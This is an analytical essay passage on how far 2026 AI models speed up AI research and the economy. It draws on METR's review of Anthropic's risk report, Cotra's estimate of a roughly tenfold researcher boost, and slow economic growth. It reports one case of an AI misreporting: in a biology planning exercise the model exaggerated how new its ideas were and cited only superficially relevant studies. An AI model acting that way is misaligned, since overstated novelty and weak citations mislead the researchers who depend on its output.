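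Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

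Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, drew a stronger conclusion from it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must have sped up the researchers themselves far more than twofold. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She widens this to between 2 and 3, because METR's estimate is uncertain.
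2. Better algorithms require both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour gets a boost, the boost has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which gives 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labour. She therefore guesses that the current boost is about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a boost of about 12. Cotra compares a tenfold boost to researchers living ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth much more than having ten times as many colleagues.

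Her estimate fits the 26% only if AI also helps a great deal with the other 74%. If the percentages refer to working time before AI, and Claude's 26% now takes no time, people must do the rest more than seven times as fast to get a tenfold boost overall. The second step also depends on labour and computation mattering equally. If labour mattered more, a smaller boost would produce the same progress.

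### A tenfold boost without tenfold growth

By December 2026, the world economy was still far from passing the growth test. This may be because the models still lack some of the necessary abilities, or because their effects take time.

There is evidence for the first. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which specialists used Mythos 5.2 to plan biology research. Graders thought the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, and 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario said that without it they could not have finished in the 16 hours available. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also exaggerated how new its ideas were and cited studies that were only superficially relevant.

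The case for delay rests partly on how recent the evidence is. Anthropic's 26% refers to August and METR's assessment ended in October, so any effect on the wider economy has had only a few months to appear. The absence of rapid growth is therefore much better evidence that AI has not yet had a transformative effect than that it is incapable of one.

AI research is a better test because the delay is shorter. AI developers have the newest models first, their employees know how to use them, and much of the work happens on computers. Even so, if Cotra's estimate is right, speeding up researchers about tenfold has only doubled the pace of progress, since experiments still need computing power. Industries that depend on laboratories, construction or official approval could lose even more of the gain. METR's finding applies mainly to well-specified tasks, so the effect on other work may be smaller.

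Judging by these figures, capability seems to overstate effect, at least when capability means how much faster people can work. Cotra's definition is stricter, because copies of a transformative model would have to find ways around such bottlenecks across the whole economy. A model that doubles the pace of research at its own developer probably does not meet that definition.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI could bring a series of transformative changes as it produces breakthroughs in different areas of science and technology, rather than one transformative step when human-level AI appears. The models of 2026 entered an economy that earlier models had already begun to change, so economic statistics cannot show what effect the 2026 models would have had on the economy of 2020.
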